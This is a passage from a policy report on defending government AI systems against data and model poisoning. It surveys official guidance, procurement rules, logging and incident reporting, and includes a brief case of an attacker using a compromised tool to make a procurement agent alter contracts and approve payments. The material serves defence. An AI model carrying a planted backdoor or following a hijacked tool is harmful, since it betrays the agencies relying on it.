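If a model starts to misbehave after an update, the quickest fix is to return to the previous version. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the five-country guidance on AI agents, recommends building in the ability to do this from the start. For the trade ministry's assistant, the saved version should include the model, its settings, the documents it searches and its stored memories, since an attacker may have corrupted any of them.

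The ministry can restore an earlier saved version if it knows roughly when the model was poisoned, unless every saved version descends from the same poisoned base model. The alternatives are to retrain the model or prune the parts that seem responsible for the bad behaviour, though Hershkovitz calls pruning and similar repairs immature and costly. NIST also describes "poison forensics", which traces a bad output back to the training samples that caused it. A supplier could do this, but a ministry would need access to the training data.

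### What the official guidance asks for

Four documents set out most of the official advice, which is binding only if a law, an agency's policy or a contract adopts it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that agencies and contractors are "encouraged" to review the data guidance. NIST calls its guidelines voluntary. The guidance on agents makes recommendations, and the Center for Internet Security is a nonprofit with no power over the states it advises.

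The data guidance is the most specific about suppliers. It says buyers should "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens the certificate considerably, because a supplier who has never looked for poisoned data can honestly sign it. The guidance also says developers should ideally provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results, and a buyer would learn more from that evidence than from the certificate.

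NIST's document is a reference work and imposes no duties. It sorts poisoning by what the attacker wants, such as general damage, errors on chosen cases or a backdoor, and a buyer can ask a supplier which of these it has tested for. It warns that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers. It also describes poisoning as difficult to carry out in the real world. Besides the chatbot Tay, its documented cases include attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails and a manipulation of malware classification on VirusTotal. In each case the system kept learning from what strangers sent it. A government fraud detector that retrains on new applications would be exposed in the same way.

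The guidance on agents, published in May 2026, is the strictest. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad access. They want a registry of trusted outside components and a list of approved tools and versions. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

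The Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk to Generative AI* (2026) recommends six steps for American states and cities: limiting access, requiring approval for risky actions, setting rules for staff use, training, keeping an inventory of what each AI tool can reach, and including AI in security tests. These steps are aimed at prompt injection and would do little against a model poisoned before a city bought it. But a small city can follow most of them without hiring a machine-learning specialist, and the inventory would also help if a supplier announced that one of its models was compromised.

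### Buying rules and bans on foreign models

Procurement rules can bind suppliers, because a company that wants the contract has to accept its terms. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda covering AI in most federal agencies. One requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if it falls short, though officials can grant waivers. The other, on purchasing, directs agencies to favour American AI and to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. A third memorandum, from December 2025, directs agencies buying language models to ask for basic documentation about them. None of the three is mainly about poisoning, and the purchasing rules exclude national security systems.

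Some governments have taken the blunter step of banning foreign models. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices in February 2025, and the US defence authorisation act signed that December required the Pentagon to remove them from its systems. Such a ban stops staff from sending data to a Chinese company and keeps out a model that wrote worse code when CrowdStrike's prompts mentioned Tibet. It is a weaker defence against poisoning more broadly, because an American model may have been trained on a Chinese model's answers, as the Llama version CrowdStrike tested was, or on web text that a foreign state planted. Buyers therefore need to check what a model was trained on as well as who sells it.

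The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to guard against poisoning. It requires "high-risk" systems, which include many used for public benefits, visas and policing, to have measures against data poisoning and model poisoning "where appropriate". It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for such uses. Britain's code of practice on the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary.

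### China's warning

In August 2025, China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, publicly warned about poisoned AI data. It said that if 0.01% of a model's training text is false, harmful output rises by 11.2%, and that even 0.001% raises it by 7.2%. It also worried that false text written by one model would end up in the training data of the next. It recommended controlling data at the source, assessing risks and cleaning datasets regularly, which are close to the Western remedies.

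The percentages mean little without the size of the dataset and the kind of attack. The warning is evidence that Chinese officials take the threat seriously, but not that anyone has poisoned a Chinese government system.

Several rules took effect in the following months. Since September 2025, Chinese services have had to label AI-generated content, which should make that content easier to keep out of training data. National standards on generative AI, which are formally recommendations, came into force in November and include one on the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is binding but calls only in general terms for closer monitoring of AI risks. The ministry's warning did not prompt the labelling rules or the standards, which were published before it.

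China's rules on harmful content also cover politics, so a filter built to satisfy them may remove accurate reporting along with poisoned data.

### What to log and whom to tell

An agency that suspects an attack needs to reconstruct what its assistant read and did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend logging users' prompts, tool calls, retrieved information, and changes to memory and permissions. Recording which version of the model was running would also help. Agents should not be able to write to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete them.

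The guidance shows why recording only an agent's actions is not enough. In its example, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. Only a record of what the agent had read would point to the tool. Such logs are large and repetitive, as the guidance acknowledges, and someone has to review them. The Center for Internet Security recommends regular reviews, according to Help Net Security.

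US federal civilian agencies must report a security incident to CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, within an hour of identifying it, and must tell Congress about a major one within seven days. The legal definition of an incident includes harm to the integrity of information, so it should cover data poisoning. But the reporting period starts only when someone identifies the incident, and staff may never recognise a slightly wrong risk score as one. Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to regulators, normally within 15 days, but a slanted summary that harmed nobody would probably not count.

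Suppliers often learn of an incident before the government does and may be slow to report it, as OpenAI was with the Australian Medicare breach. A contract could prevent such delays by specifying whom the supplier must notify and by when. It could also require the supplier to report suspected poisoning of a model before confirming it, since confirmation may take months.

### Working while a model is under suspicion

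Suppose the trade ministry learns that its grant-scoring model may have been trained on doctored files. Switching everything off would stop payments to honest exporters, but carrying on could send money to hostile ones. The ministry could first stop the agent from routing or paying, while still letting it summarise. The guidance on agents recommends preparing such restrictions in advance and having them apply automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly. Staff should also save a copy of the suspect model and its logs before anyone repairs it, or the evidence may be lost.

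If a model is withdrawn because its training data may have been poisoned, an earlier version may be safe to use if it predates the doctored files. A model from another supplier can be used as a check, although two models trained on the same web pages can share an error. Staff have to handle the remaining work and should begin with the decisions that are hardest to reverse, such as large payments. They should also recheck some past approvals, especially cases that skipped human review because the model gave them a low score.

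Hershkovitz advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will happen and to rehearse what officials will do when an AI's output is plausible but unreliable. This is sound advice even if no state attacks, because a model that fails by accident causes the same disruption. Following it requires agencies to keep enough staff who can still do the work by hand.

### Where practice falls short

Public audits suggest that many governments lack even a reliable list of their AI systems. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found incomplete or inaccurate data in the AI inventories of 15 of 20 federal agencies. British ministries are supposed to publish records of the algorithms they use in decisions that affect the public, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 records online in January 2025. Both governments may have improved since. Recorded uses of generative AI also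 grew quickly, from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 at 11 American agencies that the GAO examined. The audits covered inventories and management, and did not test any model for poisoning.

The states have less money for such checks, and in NASCIO's survey many of their AI officers could not enforce their own policies. The Center for Internet Security considers prompt injection a growing threat to state and local governments. Since June 2025, however, it has charged them for membership of the centre where they share warnings about attacks. The smallest governments, which have the least expertise of their own, may be the most likely to drop out.

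The widest gap is between the advice on agents and how governments use them. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, co-wrote the recommendation to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive work. By the time it appeared, defence staff had built 100,000 agents on a platform where some tools may handle sensitive unclassified material. Many of those agents may do only low-risk work, such as formatting spreadsheets. Without a public inventory of what they can read and do, outsiders cannot tell how many go beyond the advice.
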